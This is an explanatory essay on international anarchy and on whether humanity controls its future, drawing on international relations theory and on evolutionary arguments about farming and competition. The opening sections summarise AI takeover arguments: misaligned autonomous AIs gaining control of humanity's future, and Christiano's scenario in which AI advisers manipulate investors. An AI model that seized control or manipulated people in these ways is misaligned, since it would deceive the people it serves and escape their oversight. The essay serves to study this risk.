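# International anarchy and whether humanity controls its own future

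## What international anarchy is, and why it matters to claims about losing control

International anarchy is the absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce rules on them. The term does not mean disorder. Most scholars of international relations start from the observation that the world's nearly two hundred states have no common government. They disagree about what follows: whether these states must be rivals, how far they can cooperate anyway, and whether they would do better to put an authority over themselves. This old dispute is now also relevant to research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Some researchers warn that humans could lose control of the future to AI systems, which raises the question of whether humans control it now, with nobody in charge of them all.

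Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) gives one of the more careful versions of the warning. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of tasks humans can. Ngo calls the warning the second species argument, because humans would become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The argument has four steps. First, people will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans, meaning much better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world. Second, these AIs will act on their own in pursuit of long-term, large-scale goals, because many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour and goals will sometimes generalise to a larger scope. Third, the goals will by default be misaligned, or at odds with what humans want, because human desires are complex and developers' tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.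 Fourth, these autonomous, misaligned AIs will gain "control of humanity's future" through superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination.

Ngo is most confident of the first step, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident of the second, in each case assuming that the earlier steps hold. His main doubt is whether AIs would pursue large goals of their own. If they did, and if those goals conflicted with human ones, he thinks it comparatively likely that the AIs would end up in control.

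Ngo qualifies the fourth step, though, by saying that the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly their operators constrain them, and "how well humans can cooperate politically and economically". The last condition depends partly on international politics. Coordination is one of the advantages he expects AIs to have, and it is a bigger advantage against opponents who coordinate badly. A government that sees signs that it is losing control of its most capable systems may want to shut them down but keep them running for fear that a rival government would not shut down its own. States have no common authority that could order both to do so.

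### The objection that there is no control to lose

The same lack of unity raises a doubt about the warning itself, because nobody decides for humanity, and humanity cannot lose control it does not have. In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, Ben Garfinkel points out that over the past ten thousand years no one decided that settled farming would displace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex, that slavery would become common or that social hierarchies would harden. Nor, in his view, did anyone meaningfully choose the transition to the modern world, or even really understand it. Although some groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence, he argues that no generation gets to choose the future as long as competitive pressure is strong or random drift is substantial, so it is unclear what "losing control" of it would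 mean.

Garfinkel's examples reach back to a time before there were states, and they rest on competition and drift of every kind. International anarchy gives the objection a narrower footing in the present. Even if people today understood where the world was heading and cared about it, no body would have the power to settle the matter for everyone. Set out in premises, the objection runs as follows:

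1. Humanity can lose control of its future only if it has that control now.
2. Humanity has control of its future only if it can choose among possible futures, and what happens follows the choice.
3. Humanity can choose in this way only through an authority that decides for everyone, or through states that coordinate well enough to decide together.
4. No authority decides for everyone, because states live in international anarchy.
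5. States do not coordinate well enough to decide together.
6. So humanity does not control its future now, and AI cannot make it lose that control.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Premise 4 is the least controversial. Advocates of world government accept that it is true now but want to change that. Theorists of cooperation between states dispute premise 5. Premise 3 is already a concession to them, because its second half allows for choice without a single agent. A stricter critic would remove that half and would then not need premise 5.

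The concession has some support. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper whose research Garfinkel supervised, counts a future as chosen even when it is a compromise that leaves no one completely satisfied, provided it falls within the range of bargains open to the dominant actors beforehand. He excludes a future that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen, which he calls an evolutionary future. This uses the word "humanity" generously, because a handful of powerful governments could strike the bargain on everyone else's behalf. Still, his definition shows that a choice need not come from one decision-maker or have unanimous support.

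A reader who replied to Garfinkel found a way around Premise 1, which looks like a truism, by arguing that misaligned AI could cause humanity to lose the *potential* to control its future. That would be a loss even if humanity had never exercised any control. Similarly, a guardian who sells a company that a child has inherited takes something from the child, even though the child has never run it. Anyone who makes this argument has to show that the potential is real, which means showing that humanity could some day organise itself well enough to choose. Another reader made the stronger claim that AI will take control one way or the other, so shaping the transition is humanity's first and last opportunity to take control.

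Garfinkel had already offered something close to this among three sharper versions of the worry. First, humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control by coordinating strongly and then locking certain things in, and mishandling AI could waste it. Second, even the most powerful individuals may come to have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings. He gives the example of the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people inside a simulation. Those people may not have much less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less over their own lives. Third, future people may be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Garfinkel points out that all three could happen even if AI systems behaved roughly as their users intended. He compares a missed opportunity to coordinate on AI with the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American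 proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. He blames politics for most of that failure, and the technical design of the bomb for very little of it.

The objection casts doubt on the common description of the outcome as a loss of control, which assumes that humans are in control today. It doesn't rule out Ngo's fourth step as he words it, in which AIs *gain* control of humanity's future, because an AI could in principle gain a kind of control that nobody held before.

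### Anarchy, order and the Security Council

A sovereign is an authority with the final say in a territory and the force to back it. Most people live under one. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought that life without one would be chaos. In his "state of nature" there is no government, anyone may use force at any time, and everyone must be ready to respond with force. Realists, the theorists who stress the competitive side of world politics, see states in a similar position. According to *Political Realism in International Relations* (Korab-Karpowicz, 2010), they argue that each state is responsible for its own survival because no common authority makes and enforces rules. They call this condition self-help. Kenneth Waltz later built the best-known modern theory of world politics on this idea.

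Yet relations between states are often orderly. Someone in Nairobi who posts a letter to Oslo pays the Kenyan post office, and a Norwegian postal worker delivers it. No world authority could punish Norway if its postal service threw the letter away. The service delivers it because Norwegians want their own letters to reach Kenya and because the two countries have agreed on rules that suit both. This kind of order needs no sovereign, but mail is an easy case because neither country has much to gain by cheating.

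Order is harder to establish when states can gain by cheating. In a collective action problem, each party does best by not contributing, though all would gain if all contributed. Suppose each of ten states can pay 3 units for a measure, such as a cut in pollution, that brings a benefit of 1 unit to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten pay, each receives 10 and spends 3, a net gain of 7. But a state that doesn't pay while the other nine do receives 9 and spends nothing. Whatever the others do, a state is 2 units better off not paying, because it would spend 3 and get back only 1. If all ten reason this way, none pays, and each gets nothing instead of a net gain of 7.

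A sovereign can solve the problem by fining anyone who holds back. With a fine of 3 units, paying becomes the better choice for everyone. Nobody has the authority to fine states, so premise 5 depends on whether anything else can have the same effect. The stakes can be very high. Assadi describes nuclear disarmament as a collective action problem, and says similar arguments could apply to pandemics, climate change and even defence against asteroids, which benefits every country whether or not it helped pay.

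The United Nations Security Council comes closest to being an exception. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, member states agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Once the Council has determined that a threat to the peace exists, Article 41 lets it call on members to cut off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations. According to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, the Council has imposed measures ranging from comprehensive trade sanctions to arms embargoes and travel bans, and has set up criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

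The Security Council's power to use force is much weaker in practice than on paper. The UN Charter provides for special agreements under which states would place troops at the Council's disposal, but states have never concluded any. The United Nations acknowledges that it has no armed forces of its own, that no state is obliged to supply troops in a particular situation, and that it must negotiate afresh for each operation. When the Council authorises force, it therefore depends on states that are willing to fight.

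The Security Council also cannot act against any of its five permanent members. Under the voting rule in the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes, including the concurring votes of the permanent five. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. States cannot easily change the rule because, as the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Security Council* explains, an amendment to the Charter also requires the approval of the five. The Council can therefore legally bind most states, and it can coerce some of them when powerful members use their strength on its behalf. But it has neither final authority over the most powerful states nor the force to coerce them, so premise 4 still holds.

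### Three senses of control

Premise 2 equates control with choice. Writers on AI and the long-term future also use "control" to mean other things, and much of the disagreement over whether humanity controls its future comes from switching between these meanings without saying so.

*Control as choice* means that an agent selects among possible futures, and what happens follows from its selection. The Moon landing is a clear example on a modest scale, since the United States government decided in 1961 to put people on the Moon and did so in 1969. In *The Choice Transition*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas (2024) cite the landing and the eradication of smallpox as examples of what humans can do when they take on a grand project. But they find that humans are good at steering only on small and medium scales. Today's world, with its nuclear weapons, social media and changing climate,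 does not look much like what people in the 1870s were presumably hoping for. They give three reasons for this limit: people understand little about long-run trajectories, many care mostly about the near term, and they struggle to work together. Anarchy is mainly relevant to the third reason. A world government could settle disputes between states and still have very little idea where its decisions would lead in two hundred years.

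*Control as share of influence* requires less agreement. Humans have it if they make most of the purposeful effort that shapes events, whether or not they agree. For example, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas list the creation of the internet among deliberate efforts to shape the world, all of which had important unexpected consequences. Engineers, companies, governments and users pulled the internet in different directions, and nobody chose the result, but the purposes were human. Paul Christiano has something like this in mind in *What failure looks like* (2019), when he describes humans "thinking and talking about the future they want" as a powerful force that can steer society's trajectory. He fears that this force will weaken as AI systems, refined by trial and error, get better at pursuing easily measured goals. Investors might still own shares in ever more profitable companies, for example,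 while their advisers manipulated them into believing that their money was making a difference. Human values would eventually be one force among many, and not an especially strong one. Ngo treats this scenario as separate from the second species argument, and in 2020 he gave little credence to arguments about slow structural change until researchers had examined them more thoroughly.

*Control as prevention* is the ability to stop outcomes that nearly everyone rejects, without choosing a particular future. Nuclear war is the obvious example. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) notes that no one had used an atomic bomb in war in the seventy-three years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that only nine states had nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and efforts against proliferation. States avoided nuclear war under anarchy, including during the Cold War, when the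 two sides at one point had 70,000 warheads between them.

How much of that record counts as control is debatable. Bostrom attributes much of it to luck, because a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He argues that if anyone had been able to build one from glass, metal and a battery, treaties between governments would not have been enough. He calls the present state of the world a "semi-anarchic default condition", in which there is no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are involved. On this view, states have prevented some disasters but have no assurance that they could prevent the next.

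The objection changes considerably if premise 2 uses a sense of control other than choice. If control means a share of influence, anarchy is almost irrelevant, because humans could be as divided as ever and still have nearly all the influence, and AI could take much of it. If control means prevention, premise 5 has to be that states cannot coordinate even to stop what nearly all of them reject, and the nuclear record is at least some evidence against that. The objection keeps its original force only if control means choice, and it then depends on showing that states cannot make the necessary choices together.

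## The structural realist case that no one directs world politics

Structural realists give the best-known reasons for doubting that states can make such choices together. They hold that anarchy and the distribution of power, more than the wishes of states, explain recurring patterns in world politics, such as arms races, alliances against whichever state is growing too strong, and war. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, set out the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He thought that even well-meaning and well-informed leaders in the same position would get much the same results.

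### Structure and the tyranny of small decisions

By structure, Waltz meant how the parts of a political system stand in relation to one another, leaving aside what each part is like inside. The structure of a system of states has two elements. The first is the ordering principle, which is either hierarchy, where some parts have the right to command and others must obey, or anarchy, where none has the right to command. The second is the distribution of capabilities, or how population, territory, wealth and military strength are spread among states. Waltz mostly summarised this distribution by counting the great powers. John Ruggie's *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* (1983), a critical essay on the book, contrasts Waltz's view with that of the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, who saw the world as a hierarchy built on unequal economic exchange. Waltz instead treated anarchy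 as the basic fact and self-help as its consequence.

Waltz compared world politics to a market. Firms want high profits, but a firm that charges more than its competitors loses customers, so all of them cut prices and their profits fall. None of them wanted that result, and none can stop it alone. Similarly, states that want only to be safe build up their forces and look for allies, and power tends towards a balance even if every state would prefer to be stronger than the others.

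This can happen even when leaders calculate badly. John Mearsheimer, another structural realist, points out in *Reckless States and Realism* that Waltz repeatedly rejected the assumption that states are rational agents. In Waltz's account, states that compete badly suffer and the rest copy those that do well, much as firms copy a successful rival or go out of business.

Waltz thought that leaders who see these effects often cannot adjust, because understanding a structural effect does not free anyone from it. A depositor who expects a bank run does best to withdraw early, even knowing that the bank would survive if nobody rushed to withdraw. Waltz called such cases the "tyranny of small decisions", a phrase from the economist Alfred Kahn. Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers drove or flew whenever the weather allowed, the railway lost money, and the service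 ended. Many of them might have paid something to keep a train for snowy days, but nobody asked them, and they only ever chose how to make their next trip.

Waltz concluded that the only remedies for strong structural effects are structural changes. In his example, most shopkeepers may prefer a six-day week, but if a few open on Sundays, the others have to follow or lose trade. Appeals to their better nature will not help much, whereas a law that closes every shop on Sundays gives most of them what they wanted. States have no legislature that could pass an equivalent law. While each state has to look after itself, Waltz wrote, "no one can take care of the system". He accepted that some problems threaten the whole world, but he thought that the urgency of a problem does not create an agency that can solve it.

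Unlike some other realists, Waltz did not conclude that the world should have a government. He expected the prospect of one to lead states to prepare for a world civil war over who would run it.

In his later essay *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argued that only a change *of* the system, which would end anarchy itself, would make his theory obsolete. Changes *in* the system happen all the time. He thought nuclear weapons were perhaps the greatest such change in all of history, yet international politics remained a matter of self-help. He expected this to hold even if every state became a democracy, because with no outside authority to protect it, no state could be sure that today's friend would not be tomorrow's enemy.

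### The security dilemma

Self-help can harm even states that only want to keep what they have. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma. When a state that fears attack acquires power to protect itself, its neighbours become less secure and prepare for the worst. The first state then has more to fear than before, so all may end up worse off.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) recounts that between the world wars the British politician Ramsay MacDonald assured Japan that nobody wanted it to be insecure. Jervis accepts that this may have been true, but a navy strong enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. States have fewer ways to protect themselves without alarming others than a person does, who can put bars on the windows and worry only burglars.

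Jervis starts from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau about a group of hunters. If they all hold their positions, they will trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Unlike the parties to a collective action problem, every hunter will do his part as long as the others do theirs, because he prefers the stag to the rabbit. But a hunter who doubts the others, or who suspects that they doubt him, will settle for the rabbit.

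States have more reason for doubt than the hunters, because a government that is content today cannot bind its successors. This is a commitment problem, in which parties cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement they would later gain by breaking. Jervis found an example in a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built a railway there, if Russia did, and if both did. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. He therefore favoured building, and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

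Given all this, Jervis asks why we are not all dead. Part of his answer is that states are harder to destroy than people. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what others do. The rest depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence and whether other states can tell forces meant for attack from forces meant for defence, both of which vary from one period to another.

The balance between attack and defence affects both arms races and crises. Suppose defence has the advantage, so a state can offset each extra dollar its neighbour spends on arms by spending 50 cents. If the neighbour spends another $100 million, the state responds with $50 million, the neighbour responds with $25 million, and the increases shrink towards zero. If attack has the advantage and offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the same first step leads to $150 million, then $225 million, with no natural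 stopping point. In a crisis where attack has the advantage, whoever strikes first may win quickly, so a government that expects war has reason to start it.

European leaders before 1914 believed that attackers had the advantage. Bismarck's wars had been short, fairly cheap and decisive, and they expected the next one to be similar. So they lined up allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets and, once war seemed likely, felt strong pressure to move first. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders a huge advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches, which would have threatened nobody, instead of into enemy territory. War might still have broken out, but not because each side feared moving a few days too late.

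When states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, a peaceful state can arm without frightening its neighbours. It also gets some warning of aggression, because an aggressor has to acquire weapons that a peaceful state would not need. A fortress is fairly clearly defensive, since it cannot cross a border, but many weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to draw this distinction, with little success, though most agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

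Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Arms races are likely, and a crisis can easily become a war. Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it, came close. | The dilemma remains but is milder, and peaceful states can often all be fairly secure. Most periods of history were like this. |
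| **They can be told apart** | States can arm without threatening others, but aggression may pay. An example would be a world of missile submarines that an enemy could easily find. | Peaceful states have no reason to acquire offensive forces, and aggressors give themselves away. An example would be a world of missile submarines that are hard to find. |

Submarines appear in the table because of how nuclear deterrence works. Nobody can defend a city against a large nuclear attack, but an attacker who will be destroyed in return has no reason to attack. Jervis therefore treats deterrence as equivalent to a strong defence. Missiles on land can retaliate against cities, but they can also destroy the other side's missiles, so each side worries when the other builds more. Missiles on submarines are poor weapons against other submarines. If both sides relied on them, either could add to its fleet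 without forcing the other to respond, provided that neither got good at hunting submarines and that both thought a limited nuclear war was impossible.

All four worlds are equally anarchic. The lack of a common authority makes the security dilemma possible, but its severity depends on weapons and geography, and on what leaders believe about them.

### Why a state might refuse a deal that benefits it

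Jervis's peaceful states fail to cooperate because they don't trust each other. Joseph Grieco thought distrust was only part of the problem. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), he criticized scholars who accepted that anarchy makes cooperation harder but argued that international institutions could help states cooperate anyway. Grieco thought they had misunderstood how anarchy holds states back. Institutions may reassure a state that its partner won't cheat, but the state may still worry that an honest partner will gain more from the agreement and later use that advantage against it. Waltz had likewise argued in 1979 that an insecure state has to ask who will gain more, as well as whether both will gain.

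Grieco put this in a formula. The value of an agreement to a state is *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is what the state itself gains, *W* is what its partner gains, and *k* is how much the state minds a gap between them. Suppose a trade agreement would bring 4 units to state A and 2 units to state B. If *k* is 1.5, the agreement is worth 2 − 1.5 × (4 − 2) = −1 to B, so B refuses even though it would gain 2 units. If *k* is 0.5, the agreement is worth 1 to B, and B accepts. Grieco expected *k* to be larger when the partner was an old enemy than when it was an ally, but never to be zero.

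A could rescue the deal by giving B 1 of its 4 units. Each side would then gain 3, and both would prefer the deal to no deal. Relative gains therefore prevent an agreement only when the two sides cannot even out the benefits. This can happen if A gains something it cannot hand over, such as experience with a military technology, or if B cannot tell how much A has gained.

The political scientist Steven Miller makes a more basic objection in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024). Drawing on work by R. Harrison Wagner and Robert Powell, he argues that anything important enough to fight over can be divided, and that whatever one side gets, the other does not. All such gains are relative, so it makes little sense to ask whether states care about absolute or relative gains. On this view, the question is why states sometimes fail to agree on a division and keep to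 it, and the answer has more to do with commitment problems than with any special dislike of falling behind.

Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that Grieco's argument is also weaker when there are more than two competitors. If a third state, C, has no part in the deal and B compares itself with the average of its two rivals, B does not fall behind. A gains 4 and C gains nothing, an average of 2, which is also what B gains. B will therefore accept the original deal even if *k* is 1.5. Snidal agrees that relative gains impede cooperation when there are only two rivals, but they explain much less in a world with many states of comparable weight.

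### When the great powers manage things

Waltz allowed that states sometimes address common problems. Chapter 9 of his book, on the management of international affairs, discusses who might keep the peace and deal with what he called the four p's: pollution, poverty, population and proliferation. He agreed with the usual view that no nation can solve these problems alone, but argued that somebody has to supply the means and bear most of the cost, and that under anarchy only great powers can do so.

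Great powers will sometimes want to act for the sake of the whole system, because a large state receives a large share of the benefits. In the earlier pollution example, none of the ten states had reason to spend 3 units on a measure that brought each of them 1. Suppose one of them is so large that it receives 4 of the 10 units. It will spend the 3 units whatever the others do, because it still gains 1, and the smaller states will benefit without spending anything. Waltz expected great powers to act this way more often when there were few of them and when they were much stronger than everyone else. When there are several great powers, some care mainly about their own region, but when there are only two, as during the Cold War, their rivalry gives each a reason to care about events everywhere.

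Waltz recognized that great powers manage the international system for their own reasons. The conditions that make them more willing to look after the system also make them more willing to interfere in weaker states' affairs. With the American war in Vietnam in mind, he warned that a state with a wide margin of power is free to react to minor dangers and pursue pet projects abroad.

Waltz's account is also in tension with Grieco's. Waltz thought two great powers would manage the world better than five, but two dominant rivals are the pair most likely to refuse a deal because the other would gain more. They should cooperate most easily where the burden falls mainly on others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 fits this expectation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on its core terms, which let them both keep their nuclear weapons and barred most other members from acquiring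 any.

### Does it follow that humanity has no control?

Realists conclude that the results of world politics do not follow from what states intend. They do not go on to argue that humanity has no control over its future, which would require showing that the results are impossible to change as well as unintended. House prices, traffic jams and birth rates also result from millions of separate decisions, but few people would say that a country therefore has no control over its affairs. A government can change traffic, for example, by building a railway or charging drivers to use the roads.

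Realists do have an argument that humanity lacks control, in the sense of choice, over some problems. The residents of Ithaca could in principle have voted to subsidise their railway, but nobody can put an arms race to a vote of all humanity and enforce the result. Where a state would endanger itself by acting first, and no great power has enough at stake to solve the problem alone, humanity lacks this control unless states find another way to act together. Theorists of cooperation think they can, because states deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating later. Constructivists such as Alexander Wendt add that anarchy need not make states enemies.

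But Waltz claimed less than the added step requires. He later wrote that structures "shape and shove" states without determining what they do, and he meant his theory to explain a few large patterns, not the whole course of history. Some important things have also changed while anarchy stayed the same. Waltz credited nuclear weapons, for example, with keeping the peace among the great powers.

Governments did some of this deliberately. During the 1950s the superpowers relied on bombers and missiles that an enemy could have destroyed on the ground, which would have given an advantage to whoever struck first. Jervis notes that they replaced these weapons partly because they had come to understand the danger. Nobody had chosen nuclear deterrence as a way to run the world, but once it existed, two hostile governments made it less likely to fail. They did so without any authority above them, mostly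 through decisions that each could make alone. This is a modest example of control as prevention. It also shows that a change in weapons can sometimes have effects that Waltz attributed only to a change in structure, at least where a safer weapon is available and a state gains by adopting it first.

### Two doubts about anarchy itself

David Lake, an American political scientist, argues in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) that much of world politics is not anarchic. One state can have authority over another even if no authority stands over the whole system. Lake describes a bargain in which a dominant state provides security and order, and a subordinate state accepts some of its commands as legitimate in return. He measured American authority over other states by where the United States stationed troops, whether its partners had other allies, how far they tied their currencies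 to the dollar and how much they depended on trade with it. He found that subordinate states were more likely to join wars led by the United States. They also spent a smaller share of their income on defence, which they would be unlikely to do if they had to rely on self-help.

Waltz's later essay also contains evidence that two countries had little final say over their own affairs, although he used it to question whether democracies are peaceful towards one another. Waltz recalls that the United States sent 23,000 troops to the Dominican Republic within a week because it considered the country's elected leader too weak to keep order, and that it undermined Chile's elected government without openly using force.

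A realist can accept nearly all of this. Waltz acknowledged that real political systems mix anarchy and hierarchy, and Lake agrees that the system as a whole is anarchic. American authority over the Dominican Republic did nothing to settle disputes between Washington and Moscow, and no court could make Washington keep its side of the bargain. But Lake's findings do affect who is in control, because if many states will follow a dominant one, the number of governments that would have to agree on a common choice may be far smaller than two hundred. That would make coordination easier, but a few governments would make the choice, and the people of the subordinate states would have little part in it.

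Helen Milner, in *The Assumption of Anarchy in International Relations Theory* (1991), questions whether a clear line separates anarchy from government. If government means a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, many governments don't meet the definition, because rebels or militias control part of their territory and many citizens reject their authority. If it means institutions and laws that keep order, the international system has some too. Milner therefore prefers to think of authority as more or less centralised, in both domestic and world politics. She worries that scholars who treat anarchy as the defining fact about world politics will pay too little attention to how much states depend on one another.

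Waltz had already conceded that violence does not distinguish international from domestic politics. He noted that the most destructive wars of the century after Napoleon's defeat took place within states. Estimates of the deaths in China's Taiping Rebellion run as high as 20 million, and about 600,000 people died in the American Civil War. For Waltz, the difference was whom the victim of an attack can call on for help. Citizens of an effective state can leave their defence to public agencies, while states have to defend themselves. Where a government has collapsed, its citizens are in much the same position as states, and a realist would expect them to arm themselves and distrust their neighbours for the same reasons.

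This reply works best for the great powers, which have the least outside help to call on. It is weaker for trade, aviation or public health, where states follow many common rules and seldom fear for their survival. If Milner is right, anarchy among states is a matter of degree and varies by subject. Anyone who holds that humanity has no control to lose then has to show that the existing authority and common rules among states are not enough for the particular choices that matter most.

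## The argument that competition, not choice, shapes the long run

Structural realists explain patterns that recur, but they say much less about where history is heading. Other writers think competition also gives history a direction. In their view, rivalry between states, companies and ways of life determines over the centuries which technologies, institutions and even values survive, whatever people would have preferred. If they are right, states could keep the peace and still have little control over what the world eventually becomes.

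### What makes a future unchosen

These writers worry that competition will set a course almost no one would have chosen. Assadi calls this outcome an evolutionary future. He counts a future as evolutionary if it differs greatly and lastingly from the one the dominant actors would have brought about had they been able to set the world's course deliberately before the competition began.

Besides compromises, the term excludes competition that somebody set up for a purpose. A government may want bakers to compete for customers because that keeps bread cheap, and a constitution may make politicians compete for votes. Assadi also excludes futures in which humanity soon dies out. Collective action problems contribute to many risks of extinction, so without this exclusion the term would cover nearly everything that could go wrong.

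The definition compares the future with what people would have chosen beforehand. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a 2023 podcast interview, Assadi says that whoever lives in the future will probably think it reasonable, because many arrangements work better when the people in them want them. Workers whom competition had shaped to love work above everything else might be content, but their approval would not make the future chosen if nobody before them had wanted people to become like that. The definition also doesn't imply that an evolutionary future would be bad, and Assadi leaves that question open.

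### How farming spread

Assadi's main historical example is the change from hunting and gathering to farming. A field feeds more people than the same area of wild land, so farming communities could grow larger than bands of hunter-gatherers. The difference in growth need not have been big, since a population that grows by only 0.1% a year is about twenty times its original size after 3,000 years. When farmers ran short of land and fought their neighbours for more, they tended to win. Hunter-gatherers could move away, take up farming or die, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer.

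A world of farmers could come about without anyone wanting it, just as the travellers to Ithaca could lose their railway without any of them wanting it to close. The scientist and writer Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it for humanity. He thinks most people would have chosen differently if they could, since early farmers were worse fed and more often ill than hunter-gatherers.

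Skeletons support the claim about health in many places, though not everywhere. Hunger and disease in childhood can stunt growth, so adult height is a rough measure of childhood nutrition and health. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses of populations in Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. The usual explanation, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021), is that early farmers faced a greater risk of famine, got a narrower range of nutrients and were exposed to more infections in their settled villages.

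Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, estimated the height and body mass of 407 adults from foraging and farming populations in central and south-eastern Europe. They found that growth suffered after farming arrived, then recovered gradually over about 6,000 years, or some 240 generations. But in some other regions height stayed the same or rose. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) reports that in many places hunter-gatherers and farmers differed less clearly in body size, diet and infectious disease than the classic studies suggested.

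Health is also only part of what people care about, and hunter-gatherers left no written record of why they took up farming. The skeletons make it plausible that many people would have turned farming down, but they do not show how it spread. For that, Assadi draws on genetic evidence that farmers moved across Europe and brought farming with them, and he describes competition as "at least a plausible interpretation" of this evidence. The change was closer to a choice where foragers copied their farming neighbours because they liked what they saw.

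### Does competition select for technologies today?

Stone Age people had no way to agree on a global policy. Modern governments can at least talk to each other, but the political scientist Allan Dafoe thinks competition still constrains them. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he responds to the old argument that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it by saying that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Groups can ignore a new technology as long as no rival exploits it. Once one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

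Dafoe described this mechanism in 2015 and called it military–economic adaptationism. It applies to institutions as well as machines, because an army that moves by rail also needs engineers, timetables and a tax system that can pay for them. Waltz similarly wrote that states copy their successful rivals, but he was explaining why states behave alike, whereas Dafoe explains why societies develop along some paths and not others.

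Japan's history fits the mechanism well. Its rulers kept most foreigners out for more than two hundred years, until the United States sent warships in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports. Within a few decades the country had railways, factories and a conscript army on the European model. Seclusion was a real choice, but it lasted only while stronger states were too far away or too little interested to challenge it.

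On Dafoe's account, people have more freedom on small scales than on large ones. A city can ban cars from its centre, but a great power can hardly ban engines from its army. Competitive pressure can also change over time. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of new technology when states compete more intensely, because a country that falls behind is easier to attack or coerce. The intensity of competition depends in turn on the structure of the international system. If that is right, politics can strengthen or weaken the selection that Dafoe describes, so selection need not always be as strong as in the farming example, where it looks like a force of nature.

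### Practices that look too costly to last

Many practices that leave a country poorer or weaker survive, which suggests that competition is not always strong. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more tightly than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. A country that relaxed these rules could use more energy without the medical bills and lost working hours that pollution causes. Some constitutions and many features of the world's religions have also endured without any obvious competitive advantage.

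Some practices may be less harmful than they look. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi describes caribou hunters in Canada who used bones to divine where to hunt. This seemingly superstitious practice made their movements random, so the caribou could not learn which places to avoid. But an ingenious person can find a hidden advantage in almost any custom. Assadi accepts that a balanced view would require listing all such beliefs and finding what percentage turned out to be useful.

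His main reply is that modern societies have an unusual amount of slack, and that it may not last. The economist Robin Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime" for this reason. Income per head has risen because economies have grown faster than populations. To take invented figures, if the economy grows by 3% a year and the population by 1%, income per head doubles in about 35 years. But the laws of nature are fixed, and there is probably a best way to grow food or cool a room, so technical progress should slow as people approach it. If economic growth then fell to 0.5% while the population still grew by 1%, income per head would halve in about 140 years. Eventually people would live near subsistence again. A subsistence fisherman goes hungry if he is wrong about where the fish are, and a society of such people might be unable to turn down cheap energy.

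The competition argument depends on population growth, which may not continue. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, calls this an "evolutionary disequilibrium" and notes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks. Over many generations, groups that want large families could outnumber everyone else. Assadi gives the Amish as the classic example, but he regards the matter as unsettled and recommends a paper that argues against it. He also thinks that people who saw the modern world as short of resources did great harm, for instance through China's one-child policy. The competition argument is stronger if people create digital minds, since a computer could copy them far faster than parents can raise children.

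Assadi has a second reason to think that the slack is temporary. Technology now changes so quickly that competition has no time to weed out institutions badly suited to current technology. The proverb that generals prepare for the last war makes sense only because the next war is so different. If technology stopped changing, rivals would have centuries to find out which institutions worked best with it, and any that kept worse ones would fall behind.

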